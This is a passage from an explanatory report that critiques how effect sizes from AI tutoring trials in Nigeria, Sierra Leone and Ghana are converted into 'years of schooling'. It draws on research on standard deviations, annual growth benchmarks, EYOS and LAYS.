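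An effect of 0.9 SD is about what other studies found with similar tests. Von Hippel cites a 1982 review by Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik, in which tutoring had an average effect of 0.84 SD on narrow tests that the researchers wrote themselves and 0.27 SD on broader standardized tests. The average across all tests was 0.33 SD, and only one of the 65 studies found an effect as large as two SDs. A 2020 review of 96 randomized studies by Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan found an average effect of 0.37 SD, and none of the studies found an effect as large as two SDs.

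Even these averages may be too high for programmes that serve many schools. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (2024) combined 282 randomized trials and found effects only a third to a half as large in those most like large American programmes judged by standardized tests.

Von Hippel estimates that two standard deviations is about five years of learning in middle and high school. Anania and Burke's tests covered little besides the probability or cartography that their students studied for three weeks. The students learned a great deal of that material, but they did not advance by five years.

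### The same gain in a more uniform group

Even with a broad, independent test, the effect size still depends on how much students differ from one another. Suppose that two groups of five children both read 40 words per minute on average. In the first group, the children read 10, 30, 40, 50 and 70 words per minute, and the SD is 20. In the second, they read 34, 38, 40, 42 and 46 words, and the SD is 4. A programme then enables every child in both groups to read 3 more words per minute than they otherwise would have. The effect sizes are

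first group: 3 ÷ 20 = 0.15 SD

second group: 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 SD.

At a benchmark of 0.15 SD a year, the first group's gain converts to one year of schooling and the second group's to five, even though every child improved by the same amount.

Differences this large occur in real trials. Rossiter and colleagues collected 197 studies of education programmes in low- and middle-income countries, most of them about primary-school reading. In 45 of the studies, researchers timed children reading aloud and reported the effect both in SDs and in correct words per minute. One extra correct word per minute equalled 0.03 SD in a South African study of reading in Setswana and 0.55 SD in a Ugandan study of reading in Lugwere.

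An extra word is not quite comparable across languages, because some have longer words or more regular spelling. But language can't account for most of the range, since the SD value of an extra word differed almost fivefold among English-language tests alone. Age doesn't explain it either, since an extra word corresponded to between 0.04 and 0.55 SD on second-grade tests.

The main cause of a narrow spread in scores is the number of children who cannot read at all. When most of the control group scores zero, the standard deviation (SD) is small, and dividing by it makes even a small gain look large. Rossiter and colleagues compare two similar reading programmes in Kenya and Uganda that used the same test. The Kenyan programme raised reading speed by 14 words per minute, and the Ugandan one by slightly less than 2. In the Ugandan control group, 96 percent of children scored zero and the SD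 was 4 words per minute, compared with 29 in Kenya. Dividing each gain by its control group's SD gives an effect of nearly half an SD in both countries. Converting these effects to years would therefore give about the same amount of schooling for both programmes.

The problem also affects scores that combine several skills. Children in one Nigerian reading programme, unrelated to the Copilot trial, learned to sound out 1.5 more letters and read a third of a word more per minute. The researchers reported an effect of 0.46 SD and called the programme "highly effective and cost-effective". Children in Colombia gained more, 4.4 letters and 2.5 words per minute, but the effect was smaller, at 0.27 SD. By Evans and Yuan's range, the Nigerian gain would count as between two and three years of schooling.

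Rossiter and colleagues then ranked 85 positive effects on reading speed, once by SDs and once by words per minute. A programme in Yemen came 5th in SDs and 58th in words per minute. Most programmes moved much less, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean identical order. Effect sizes therefore help show which programmes achieved more, but they can be badly wrong about a single programme, which is usually the subject of a claim about years of schooling.

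Readers can seldom check this for themselves, because few papers report effects in both SDs and raw units. Of the 171 peer-reviewed papers that Rossiter and colleagues examined, only 23 percent did. The share reporting any raw effect fell from 78 percent before 2010 to 43 percent since 2020.

### Spread in the AI trials

The most extreme distortions occur when young children take reading tests that are too hard for them. The AI trials mostly involved older students, so a twentyfold difference is unlikely. A more common problem is that the students in a trial may be more alike than students in general.

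Simpson simulated a programme with an effect of 0.5 SD across a whole year group, then divided the year group into four classes by ability, as many schools do. Every student's improvement was the same, but the effect rose to about 0.65 SD in the top and bottom classes and 0.7 SD in the middle two. The SD was smaller within each class because its students were more alike than the whole year group.

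The Nigerian trial took volunteers from a single grade in nine city schools with computer labs. Volunteering probably did little to narrow the range of ability, since the students who signed up had done slightly better than their classmates on one earlier exam and slightly worse on the next. But the students of these nine schools may well be more alike than students across Nigeria, let alone the adults whose scores Evans and Yuan used for their benchmark. If the SD of scores in the trial was four-fifths of the SD in the benchmark population, the effect on English would fall from 0.24 to 0.19 SD on the benchmark's scale, and the conversion would fall from 1.5 to 1.2 years of schooling.

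Comparisons between subgroups can mislead when each group's gain is divided by its own SD. In one Kenyan trial, first graders in formal schools gained 0.38 of a question on a five-question reading test, and second graders gained 0.32. Rossiter and colleagues divided each gain by that grade's SD and got effects of 0.58 and 0.35 SD, which makes a small difference look large. The same problem could exaggerate the contrast between beginners and more experienced programmers in Taipei, if the researchers standardized each group's scores separately. It could not explain the negative result for grade 7 in Sierra Leone, because dividing by a different SD cannot turn a gain into a loss.

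### Effect sizes and educational importance

Simpson concludes that effect sizes do not measure educational importance. Good experimenters try to make a real difference easy to detect. They can recruit similar students, focus the test on what the programme taught and add more questions. These choices are all legitimate, but each raises the effect size without anyone learning more. Simpson suggests that "effect clarity" would have been a better name than "effect size".

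The choice of control group also affects the effect size. Simpson gives the example of two farmers. One compares a fertilizer with no fertilizer and finds that beans grow 1 cm longer. The other compares a fertilizer with manure and finds a difference of 0.5 cm. If bean lengths have an SD of 1 cm in both trials, the effects are 1 SD and 0.5 SD, but this does not show that the first farmer's fertilizer is better. The control groups in the AI trials also differ, since control students had no extra lessons in Nigeria but had a chatbot of their own in Taipei.

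Simpson criticizes league tables that rank types of teaching by their average effect size, arguing that such comparisons are sound only between studies with the same kind of control group, the same test and the same range of students. Converting an effect into years of schooling also compares studies, because the effect comes from one set of students and the benchmark from another. The conversions that use Evans and Yuan's benchmark do not meet Simpson's conditions. The Ghanaian conversion comes closest, because Henkel and colleagues took the effect and the benchmark from the same test and trial.

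Rossiter and colleagues accept much of this criticism but would keep effect sizes. Raw gains on different tests are not comparable either, and most studies in their collection used the researchers' own test. Effect sizes can be compared when the SD comes from a fixed outside population. This is the case for PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds, whose designers set the SD at 100 points. For other tests, Rossiter and colleagues ask researchers to publish the raw gain and the spread of scores with the effect size, so that readers can see what the SD was and whose scores it came from.

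In the Ghanaian trial, an extra gain of 3 points was an effect of 0.36 SD, so the SD must have been about 8.4 points. Readers who suspect that the SD among Ghanaian students in general is nearer 12 points can recalculate the effect as 0.25 SD. They can also judge whether 3 more points on a 35-question test sounds like a year of mathematics.

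## How much students learn in a typical year

How much students learn in a year of mathematics or reading depends on their age. A six-year-old learning to read improves a great deal in a year, while a seventeen-year-old's reading score may hardly change. Yet most conversions of the AI trials use Evans and Yuan's range of 0.15 to 0.21 SD a year for every age, and that range comes from adults' literacy scores. Studies of schoolchildren have found annual growth ranging from about 1.5 SD to almost nothing.

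### Comparing scores across grades

Growth is hard to measure because children of different ages take different tests. A child who gets 60 percent on the third-grade test and 60 percent on the fourth-grade test a year later has improved, because the second test was harder. Giving every grade the same test wouldn't work either, because questions that suit twelve-year-olds would be too hard for most seven-year-olds.

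Test publishers get around this with a vertical scale, which makes scores from different grades' tests comparable. They include some of the same questions in the tests for neighbouring grades. The results on those shared questions show how much better fourth graders are than third graders, and how much harder the rest of the fourth-grade test is. Other shared questions link grade 4 to grade 5, and so on, so first graders and sixth graders can be placed on the same scale even though they answer none of the same questions.

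Betebenner and DePascale point out that publishers can build such a scale in several equally valid ways, which give different amounts of growth for the same school year. They also used vertical scales from four American states to check what "years of learning" would mean for individual students. In one state, with about 65,000 students in each grade, about a third of third graders gained as much in a single year as students gained between third and fifth grade. About a quarter of the highest-scoring third graders seemed to learn nothing or to go backwards.

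Betebenner and DePascale find these results unbelievable and conclude that vertical scales cannot support claims about months or weeks of learning. Some of the scatter must be luck, however. A good or bad day can change one child's score a lot, but such days largely cancel out in the average of several hundred children. The results are therefore a strong reason not to tell parents that their child is two years ahead, but a weaker reason not to convert a trial's average effect into years of schooling.

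### Annual growth in American schools

Bloom, Hill and colleagues (2008), in *Performance Trajectories and Performance Gaps as Achievement Effect-Size Benchmarks for Educational Interventions*, calculated annual growth from the technical manuals of seven national reading tests, six of which also covered mathematics. On the reading part of the California Achievement Test, for example, kindergartners averaged 550 points in spring and first graders averaged 614. The SD across the two grades was about 46 points, so the growth was

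(614 − 550) ÷ 46 = 1.39 SD.

They repeated this for each pair of neighbouring grades and averaged the results across tests, giving more weight to the more precise figures. The table shows some of these averages. Its last column uses the reading figure for each age to convert an effect of 0.24 SD, the size of the English effect in Nigeria, into years of schooling.

| Growth from spring to spring | Reading (SD) | Mathematics (SD) | Years equal to 0.24 SD in reading |
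|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten to grade 1 | 1.52 | 1.14 | 0.16 |
| Grade 1 to 2 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.25 |
| Grade 3 to 4 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Grade 5 to 6 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Grade 7 to 8 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Grade 9 to 10 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| Grade 11 to 12 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 4.0 |

Students' scores grow much less in a year at the end of school than at the start, so the same effect converts to very different amounts of schooling. In reading, an effect of 0.24 SD equals about two months of growth at the start of school and four years in the last grade. In mathematics, it would equal 24 years in the last grade.

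The SDs on these tests hardly change from grade to grade, so the decline comes from smaller gains in points rather than a wider spread of scores. This does not prove that older students learn less, because broad tests may, as Bloom and colleagues suggest, contain too little advanced material to measure what older students learn. A student who spends grade 12 on chemistry and history may learn a great deal without improving on a general reading test. If so, the four-year figure partly reflects what the tests leave out.

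Another possible weakness is that the manuals compare different children in each grade instead of following the same children over time. Bloom and colleagues compared the two methods in two large city school districts, and the results usually agreed to within 0.10 SD. The clear exception was growth from grade 9 to grade 10, where comparing different students gave 0.66 SD in one district and 0.36 in the other, while following the same students gave 0.42 and 0.08. Some weaker students had probably dropped out before grade 10, which raised the average of those who remained. The national figures show no such jump at that age, so dropout probably affects them less.

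Lipsey and colleagues reproduce the figures and use them to show why a programme's effect should be interpreted in context. An effect of 0.15 SD in reading adds about 25 percent to a second grader's annual gain but nearly doubles a tenth grader's. This larger proportional increase does not mean that the programme for tenth graders is better or that its effect is harder to achieve. Bloom and colleagues note that young children might respond more readily to help, but that their rapid progress might also be difficult to speed up.

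### The AI trials at American growth rates

The Nigerian students were typically 15, the age of American ninth and tenth graders. At the 0.19 SD a year measured for American students of that age, the effect on their English would equal 1.3 years of schooling and the effect on the whole test 1.6 years. De Simone and colleagues reported 1.5 and 2 years. Their benchmark is therefore fairly close to the American growth rate and accounts for only a modest part of the headline figure.

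The choice of annual rate matters more for younger students. The trial in Sierra Leone covered grades 7 and 8, and its effect of 0.26 SD in mathematics would equal about ten months at American rates, instead of the 1.2 to 1.7 years that Google reported. The Ghanaian trial covered grades 3 to 8, and its effect of 0.36 SD would equal about five months for a third grader and a little over a year for an eighth grader. The distortion would be largest with a first-grade reading tutor. An effect of 0.24 SD would convert to 1.1 to 1.6 years using Evans and Yuan's range, but to two months at the American rate for that age.

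None of this shows how fast students learn in Benin City or Port Loko. Even in the United States, the rate for 15-year-olds is uncertain. Across the seven reading tests, growth from grade 9 to grade 10 ranged from 0.04 to 0.32 SD, so an effect of 0.24 SD would equal anything from nine months to six years, depending on the test.

### Six benchmarks for one programme

Matthew Baird and John Pane of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, measured how much the choice of benchmark matters. They explain their findings for general readers in RAND's *Research Rigor Is Undermined by Translating Into Years of Learning* (2019). They used data from an evaluation of personalized learning, in which schools adapt teaching to each student. The evaluation covered about 22,000 students at 100 schools, mostly in poor urban areas, and about 370,000 similar students elsewhere. All took the same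 computer-based test, which has a vertical scale, in autumn 2014 and spring 2015. The average effect was 0.13 SD in both reading and mathematics.

Baird and Pane then converted the effects into years with six different benchmarks:

- a flat 0.25 SD a year for all grades and subjects
- Bloom and colleagues' figures for each grade and subject
- national norms for growth on the test that the students took
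- the same norms, adjusted for students' starting scores
- the average growth of the comparison students in the study
- the growth of those comparison students after adjusting for their characteristics

The first two benchmarks require the most assumptions because they come from other tests, and the first also ignores age. The last two require the fewest. In mathematics, the results converged as the benchmarks got closer to the students in the study, and the last three methods gave almost identical averages over grades 1 to 10. In reading, however, the average ranged from 0.23 to 1.13 years, a nearly fivefold difference for the same programme and test scores.

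The problem in reading came largely from grade 10, where the effect was just under 0.09 SD. In grade 11, which Baird and Pane left out of those averages, the programme seemed to do harm, with an effect of −0.20 SD.

| Benchmark | Grade 10 reading (years) | Grade 11 reading (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat 0.25 SD a year | 0.34 | −0.80 |
| Bloom and colleagues | 0.44 | −1.06 |
| Norms for the same test | 1.16 | not available |
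| Norms adjusted for starting score | 15.89 | 37.11 |
| Comparison students' growth | 5.26 | −275.62 |
| Comparison students' growth, adjusted | 1.36 | −11.80 |

The figure of −276 years arises because the comparison students barely improved. Their average growth was about 0.0007 SD (−0.20 divided by −276). At that rate, as RAND puts it, students would have to repeat grade 11 for 276 years to make up the loss. The +37 years is even more misleading because it makes a harmful programme look very beneficial. According to the norms, students with those starting scores should have slipped back by about 0.005 SD over the year. Dividing the negative effect by this negative growth gives a positive number, so "37 years" is the amount of reading ability that ordinary students would lose in 37 years.

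### Why small benchmarks give wild answers

Such results arise because the conversion divides the effect by a year's growth. When growth is large, an error in measuring it changes the answer little. Suppose the effect is 0.24 SD and the benchmark is 0.60 SD a year, give or take 0.05. The answer lies between 0.37 and 0.44 years, a difference of less than a month. If the benchmark is 0.06 SD, with the same margin of error, the answer lies between 2.2 and 24 years. With a slightly larger error, the benchmark could fall below zero, and the answer would change from a very large positive number to a very large negative one.

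American students' reading scores grow by an estimated 0.06 SD from grade 11 to grade 12, with a margin of error of 0.11, so the true growth could be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.17 SD. An effect of 0.24 SD could therefore equal 1.4 years of schooling, any larger number, or a negative number. This makes the "4.0" in the table of growth rates too uncertain to be a useful estimate.

Uncertainty about the benchmark adds to uncertainty about the effect, but writers often ignore the benchmark's uncertainty and assume that a statistically significant effect is still significant after conversion. Baird and Pane calculated confidence intervals that allowed for more of this uncertainty. The narrowest was about a quarter of a year wide, despite the very large sample. The interval for the estimate of −276 years extended more than 5,000 years in each direction.

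The conversion can also be unreliable when students' annual growth is substantial. Reading results were most consistent in grade 6, where the six methods converted an effect of 0.10 SD into between 5 and 15 weeks. An analyst could accurately report only the 15 weeks, but readers would not know that another reasonable method gave 5.

The choice of benchmark can affect spending. The NewSchools Venture Fund, an American education fund, converted the results of an earlier study of personalized learning into 122 extra days of learning a year. On that basis, it projected that investing $4 billion in innovative schools would bring benefits worth $8 billion to $20 billion. Baird and Pane used a benchmark that needed fewer assumptions and got 25 days. They estimated that the benefits might be as low as $1.6 billion, although they do not trust the 25-day figure either.

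A similar problem affected a 2015 study of American online charter schools by CREDO, an education research group, which reported that students lost 180 days of learning a year in mathematics. Since 180 days is a whole school year, The Washington Post concluded that it was as if the students had not attended school at all. Baird and Pane's preferred method gave a loss of 128 days, which is still very bad but would mean that students learned something. CREDO's figure for Florida was a loss of about 325 days. Taken literally, this means that students learned nothing new and forgot most of a year's earlier learning.

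Baird and Pane recommend that analysts stop converting effect sizes into time, which they rank last among four ways of explaining them. For analysts who still do so, they advise basing the conversion on the growth of the study's own comparison students, publishing a confidence interval for the converted figure, and never converting where annual growth is small. They also want analysts to warn that the result does not predict the effect of more or less time at school, because researchers in such studies do not vary the length of schooling.

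### Growth during the summer and outside school

Students learn unevenly over the year, so even an accurate annual figure doesn't show how much they learn in a given month. Bloom and colleagues measured growth from one spring to the next, which includes the summer holiday, when children learn little and may forget some of what they knew. Publishers' norms for American reading tests suggest that children gain about 0.86 SD during the ten months of second grade and only 0.04 SD in the two-month summer that follows. Betebenner and DePascale note that progress also varies within the school year, with students learning different amounts in the autumn, in the early months of the year and in the last weeks before summer. Converting a third of a year's growth into "four months" assumes that every month adds the same amount.

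A deeper problem is that children would learn something in a year even without school, because they get older, talk to their families, read and play. Hans Luyten, Christine Merrell and Peter Tymms separated these influences from schooling by using Northern Ireland's strict rule for school entry. A child born there on 1 July 2003 almost always started school a year before a child born on 2 July 2003. Children born just either side of the cut-off are almost the same age and, on average, have similar abilities and families, but the slightly older ones have had an extra year of school. If scores rise smoothly with age and then jump at the cut-off, the jump measures the effect of that year.

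Luyten, Merrell and Tymms (2020), in *Absolute effects of schooling as a reference for the interpretation*, applied this method to 59,113 children aged about 7 to 10, who made up 90 percent of the pupils in three year groups. Schooling accounted for between 25 and 45 percent of the difference in scores from one year group to the next, depending on the subject and age. Its share was about 40 percent in mathematics. Its share in reading comprehension fell from 40 percent between the two younger groups to 28 percent between the two older ones.

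These shares make a large difference to the conversion. Between the two older groups, reading comprehension scores differed by 0.57 SD, of which schooling accounted for 0.16 SD. For children of that age, an effect of 0.24 SD therefore equals

0.24 ÷ 0.57 = 0.4 years of growth, or

0.24 ÷ 0.16 = 1.5 years of schooling.

A year of learning is here more than three times as large as a year of schooling, which counts only the growth that school causes, though writers often use the two terms interchangeably. Converting with the smaller figure makes the AI tutoring programmes look more impressive. It is also the right benchmark for estimating how much extra school would have the same effect as a tutor, because it leaves out what children learn by getting older. That learning should be included when measuring how far tutored students have moved ahead of their usual progress.

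*The contribution of schooling to learning gains of pupils*, an earlier study of English primary schools by Luyten, Merrell and Tymms, similarly attributed about 40 percent of the total gains to schooling. In reading, the share was only 17 percent between the last two years. Most of the 20 schools in that study charged fees, so the Northern Irish results are better evidence about ordinary pupils. Neither study covers teenagers, so it would be rash to apply these percentages to 15-year-olds in Nigeria.

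### Time-indexed effect sizes

Some researchers think that better benchmarks can fix the conversion. In *Time-Indexed Effect Size Metric for K-12 Reading and Math Education Evaluation*, Lee, Finn and Liu propose a "time-indexed effect size", the extra time the control group would need to reach the treated group's score. They still divide the effect by a benchmark for growth, but they choose that benchmark more strictly. If students took comparable tests before and after the programme, researchers can use the control group's own growth. Otherwise, they should use norms for the same subject and grade, from similar students and a test that measures the same skills.

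Lee and colleagues compiled such norms for American schools from three publishers' tests and two national studies that followed the same children for several years. Their norms count only growth during the school year. By these norms, an effect of 0.2 SD in reading equals 0.1 years in kindergarten, 0.4 years in grade 4 and a full year in grade 8.

Lee and colleagues argue that measuring effects in time can reveal patterns that are hidden when they are measured in standard deviations (SDs). In Project STAR, an experiment in Tennessee in the 1980s, schools randomly assigned young children to small or regular classes. Among children who stayed in the same type of class from kindergarten to grade 3, the advantage of small classes in mathematics shrank every year when measured in SDs, but stayed at about a month and a half in every grade when measured in time. This suggests that children in small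 classes kept the same lead, and that the advantage in SDs shrank because each month of schooling was worth fewer SDs as the children got older.

Baird and Pane's mathematics results support part of this case, since the benchmarks closest to the students in the study agreed. Using figures for the right grade also prevents the worst errors with young children, but it doesn't solve the problem of growth close to zero. For grade 11 reading, the flat benchmark of 0.25 SD gave a believable result, while the comparison students' own growth on the same test gave −276 years.

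The norms from Lee and colleagues have the same problem. In grade 12, they equate 0.2 SD in reading with 3.4 years of schooling. The gap in reading scores between Black and white Americans is about 0.7 SD in both grade 4 and grade 12, but it converts to 1.5 years in grade 4 and 13.6 years in grade 12. Lee and colleagues call the grade 12 figures questionable and suggest that students close to leaving school may not try hard on tests that don't count.

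Carefully estimated norms can also differ. For reading in grade 10, Lee and colleagues put growth at 0.40 SD a year, twice Bloom and colleagues' figure for grade 9 to grade 10. One reason is that Lee and colleagues measured growth between autumn and spring tests, which are six or seven months apart, and scaled it up to a ten-month school year. At 0.40 SD a year, the effect on English in Nigeria would equal about seven months of schooling, compared with 1.3 years at Bloom and colleagues' rate.

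Lee and colleagues offer their measure as a supplement to the ordinary effect size. They take a result of "two years" to mean that the control group, if it kept learning at its current rate, would need about two more years of schooling to match the treated group's current score on a test for their present grade. It does not mean that treated students can do the work of students two grades above them. Because growth usually slows as students get older, a real control group might take longer, or might never reach that score by repeating the same material.

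Few of the AI trials can use the method as Lee and colleagues intend. The Ghanaian conversion already works in much the same way. But in Sierra Leone, the control classes improved too little for their growth to be a usable divisor, and the Nigerian trial had no earlier scores on its own test to measure growth from.

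## How equivalent years of schooling are calculated

The Nigerian and Sierra Leonean conversions use a benchmark from a survey of adults. Evans and Yuan estimated how much students in low- and middle-income countries normally learn in a year by comparing how well adults with different amounts of schooling could read. They called their measure equivalent years of schooling (EYOS). Ideally, they would have used a test with a vertical scale that children in many countries take in every grade, but they knew of none. PISA covers only 15-year-olds, and the household surveys that test children in India, Pakistan and East Africa cover only basic reading and arithmetic.

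### The survey and its reading test

The data come from STEP, a World Bank programme that surveyed households between 2012 and 2014. In Bolivia, Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and Vietnam, representative samples of urban adults aged 15 to 64 took a paper reading test. It tested their understanding of words, sentences and short passages. Scores ran from 0 to 500 and depended on accuracy and speed.

Evans and Yuan left out Armenia, Georgia and Ukraine, where more than half of the population had over 12 years of schooling. In the other five countries, they kept only people with 12 years or less, because reading improved little after that. This left 10,665 people, with an average age of 33 and 8.9 years of schooling. About a fifth were still at school. Average scores ranged from 126 in Ghana to 234 in Vietnam. Evans and Yuan then rescaled the scores to have a standard deviation of 1.

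### Two ways to estimate a year of learning

The simpler method, which Evans and Yuan call descriptive, starts with the average score of people with each number of years of schooling, from 0 to 12. The difference between each average and the next counts as the gain from one more year. For example, people with nine years averaged 0.08 and people with ten averaged 0.26, so the tenth year counts as a gain of 0.18 SD. The mean of the twelve differences is about 0.15 SD, and at that rate it takes 6.8 years to gain one SD.

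This method uses less of the data than it seems to. Adding up the twelve differences cancels out every average except the first and the last, which leaves

(0.39 − (−1.36)) ÷ 12 = 0.146 SD a year.

The calculation uses only the average reading scores of people with no schooling and people with exactly 12 years. The averages in between go up and down, and people with six years of schooling score 0.35 SD lower than people with five. Starting from people with one year of schooling instead of none would give 0.12 SD a year, or 8.2 years per SD. The effect on English in Nigeria would then equal 2 years of schooling instead of 1.6.

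The other method fits an equation to everyone's scores:

reading score = constant + *a* × years of schooling + *b* × age + *c* × years of schooling × age + *d* × female + error

The equation compares people of the same age and sex. The term that multiplies schooling by age allows the gain from a year of school to differ between younger and older adults. Evans and Yuan then use the equation to estimate the gain from a year of school at grade 6, usually the last year of primary school.

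The equation has two versions. The first allows each country its own starting level, so it compares people only with others in the same country. It gives 0.15 SD per year of schooling, or 6.5 years per SD. The second ignores country and gives 0.21 SD per year, or 4.7 years per SD.

The top of the range of 0.15 to 0.21 therefore comes only from the weaker version of the equation, which ignores country. Adults in the Vietnamese sample read far better than those in the Ghanaian sample and had about one more year of schooling, so this version can attribute to schooling differences that have other causes. The rate of 6.5 years per SD recovered from the Nigerian paper matches the better version, but Google's lower figure of 1.2 years for Sierra Leone depends on the weaker one.

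The equation also gives almost the same gain for every grade, falling from 0.16 SD in the first year of school to 0.14 SD in the twelfth. Because the equation has no term for growth that slows as children move up through school, these similar gains are not evidence that children learn at a steady pace. The small decline comes from differences between older and younger adults. Tests of American schoolchildren show a steep slowdown, which the equation could hardly have captured.

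### Differences between countries

Evans and Yuan also applied both methods to each country separately. The last column of this table shows the English effect in Nigeria, 0.238 SD, converted to equivalent years of schooling using those results.

| Country | Years per SD, descriptive method | Years per SD, equation | Years equal to 0.238 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolivia | 13.0 | 6.8 | 1.6–3.1 |
| Colombia | 4.8 | 9.3 | 1.1–2.2 |
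| Ghana | 10.1 | 4.4 | 1.0–2.4 |
| Kenya | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.7–2.5 |
| Vietnam | 5.8 | 7.3 | 1.4–1.7 |
| All five | 6.8 | 4.7 or 6.5 | 1.1–1.6 |

(The text of the paper gives 7.3 for Ghana under the descriptive method, but in its tables that is Kenya's figure.)

The two methods rank the countries differently by how fast their students learn. Colombia ranks fastest by the descriptive method and second slowest by the equation, while Ghana goes from second slowest to fastest. Because the results differ so much, the country figures can't show how much a year of school adds in Ghana or Colombia. Pooling the countries produces a narrower range, but mostly because averaging hides these differences.

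Estimates are higher in richer school systems. Evans and Yuan found a gain of about 0.3 SD a year when they applied the descriptive method to a similar survey of adults in Finland, and about the same in Texas using the state's reading tests for grades 3 to 8. They warn that the two results do not represent the same amount of learning. On the adult test that both countries took, a year of school adds 0.3 SD in Finland but only 0.2 SD in the United States, so an SD on the Texas school test is a different quantity from an SD on the adult test. The same warning applies to using the adult benchmark for a class of Nigerian teenagers.

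### From adults to students in a trial

The people in the survey had between one and twelve years of schooling, and some had left school decades earlier. Their reading ability probably varies more than that of 15-year-olds in the same grade, so the conversion gives too many years.

Evans and Yuan's results allow a rough estimate of this error. Schooling, age and sex together explain between 12.5 percent (Kenya) and 36 percent (Vietnam) of the variance (the square of the SD) in reading scores. Among people of the same age, sex and schooling, the SD would be between √0.64 = 0.80 and √0.875 = 0.94 of the full SD. At 6.5 years per SD, this would lower the English effect in Nigeria from 1.5 years to between 1.2 and 1.4. The correction may be larger, because students in the same schools also have similar neighbourhoods and teachers.

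The benchmark and the trial can also measure different subjects. Google used growth in adults' reading to convert an effect on mathematics in Sierra Leone. When Evans and Yuan compared types of programme, they included only studies that tested at least one of the three reading skills in the STEP test. Nobody knows how much mathematics a year of school adds in Port Loko, but in most American grades mathematics scores grow somewhat faster than reading scores. If the same is true in Port Loko, using the reading benchmark overstates the years.

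The five countries did not include Nigeria or Sierra Leone, although De Simone and colleagues describe their result as 1.5 years of ordinary schooling "in Nigeria". Evans and Yuan proposed a pooled figure partly because most countries had no data, and partly so that every programme would be compared with the same benchmark. They describe it as the growth of a student at a hypothetical school that mixes the five systems. The English effect is worth more than 1.5 years in Nigerian schools if they teach less than this hypothetical school, and fewer if they teach more.

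Another error probably makes the published years too low. People who stay at school longer tend to have been better readers already and to come from richer, better-educated families, so part of the gap between adults with six and twelve years of schooling would exist even if they had all left at the same time. The equation adjusts for age and sex but not for ability or family background. If these differences account for a quarter of the gap, a year of school adds about 0.115 SD instead of 0.154, and the English effect equals 2.1 years instead of 1.5.

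Evans and Yuan acknowledge this problem and say they do not make a strict causal claim. They add that simple comparisons and more rigorous methods have given similar estimates of the effects of schooling. But the study they cite is about the long-term effects of American teachers, so it is weak evidence for how much a year of school adds in Kenya or Bolivia.

The reading skills of people who had left school may also have changed since then. The benchmark is too high if early leavers have forgotten much of what they learned, because this widens the gap between them and people who stayed longer, and too low if they have caught up through work or daily life. Schools have also changed since the mid-1980s, when a 33-year-old surveyed in 2013 would have started primary school.

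### A faster benchmark in the article that Google cites

Because these errors run in different directions, a direct measurement of children's progress is a useful check. The source that Google gives for its conversion cites one. Near its end, *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies?* (Evans and Yuan, 2020; published in a journal in 2022) repeats the range of 0.15 to 0.21 SD a year, then cites estimates by the economist Abhijeet Singh, who used data that followed the same children over time. Singh found that a year of schooling added 0.35 to 0.40 SD in Ethiopia and India and 0.75 SD in Vietnam.

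Google used only the slower benchmark, which gives the larger number of years. The faster one would have given

0.258 ÷ 0.40 = 0.65 years and

0.258 ÷ 0.35 = 0.74 years,

or about eight to nine months instead of 1.2 to 1.7 years. At the Vietnamese rate, the effect would equal about four months. The article itself shows how much the choice matters. It says that an effect of 0.23 SD equals more than a full year by the adult benchmark, but only 58 to 66 percent of a year by Singh's figures for Ethiopia and India.

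Singh's rates are not ideal for Sierra Leone either, because they describe primary-school children, while the trial covered grades 7 and 8, when growth is probably slower. But they cast doubt on using the adult benchmark for younger students. In Vietnam, where both kinds of estimate exist, the adult survey implies 0.14 to 0.17 SD a year, less than a quarter of what Singh found. Part of that difference must come from the children's age and the narrower spread of scores among children of the same age, which are also the reasons an adult benchmark does not suit a trial with children.

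The same article warns that standard deviations are not always comparable across studies, and it contains a second benchmark. Google's report does not mention the warning or the second benchmark.

### The authors' caveats and defence

Evans and Yuan call their metric "a rule of thumb" and are more cautious about it than many who use it. They write that applying the pooled figure to other countries assumes that results are consistent across countries, and that their own results do not meet this assumption. They also note that the metric omits other benefits of school, such as social and emotional skills. Six weeks of English practice could therefore raise reading scores as much as 1.5 years of schooling but benefit children much less overall.

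They acknowledge that the same programmes might look much less impressive compared with ordinary schooling in Finland or Singapore. They don't consider this a flaw, because poor schooling is what students in many countries get.

The main argument for using equivalent years of schooling (EYOS) is that people outside education research need a way to picture a learning gain. The World Bank blog post that introduced EYOS compares it with the disability-adjusted life year, a health measure that combines years lost to early death with years lived in ill health. According to the post, that measure also depends on strong assumptions and limited data, but it has helped the public and policymakers discuss health programmes.

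The comparison with the disability-adjusted life year is fair as far as communication goes. But the disability-adjusted life year also lets people compare a disease that kills with one that disables, and EYOS does nothing similar. EYOS multiplies every effect by the same number, so programmes rank in the same order in years as in SDs. It adds only a sense of size, which depends on the assumptions about adults, subjects and countries.

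### Learning-adjusted years of schooling

De Simone and colleagues also report the Nigerian result in learning-adjusted years of schooling (LAYS), which do allow comparisons between programmes with different kinds of outcome, such as keeping children at school for longer and helping them learn more each year.

Researchers first used learning-adjusted years of schooling (LAYS) to compare countries. A South African child can expect about ten years of schooling, but average test scores there are about half of Singapore's. Those ten years therefore count as about five years at Singapore's standard.

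Angrist, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *How to Improve Education Outcomes Most Efficiently?*, adapted the measure to individual programmes. Their calculation for a learning gain starts in the same way as EYOS, by dividing the effect by a year's growth in the country concerned. It then multiplies the result by the quality of that country's schooling, meaning its annual growth as a share of annual growth in a high-performing system:

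(effect ÷ local growth) × (local growth ÷ high-performing growth) = effect ÷ high-performing growth

Local growth cancels out, so nobody needs to know how much students learn in a year in Nigeria. Angrist and colleagues set high-performing growth at 0.8 SD a year and multiply by the number of years for which the effect lasts. For the English effect in Nigeria, the results are

0.24 ÷ 0.8 × 1 year = 0.3 LAYS and

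0.24 ÷ 0.8 × 3 years = 0.9 LAYS.

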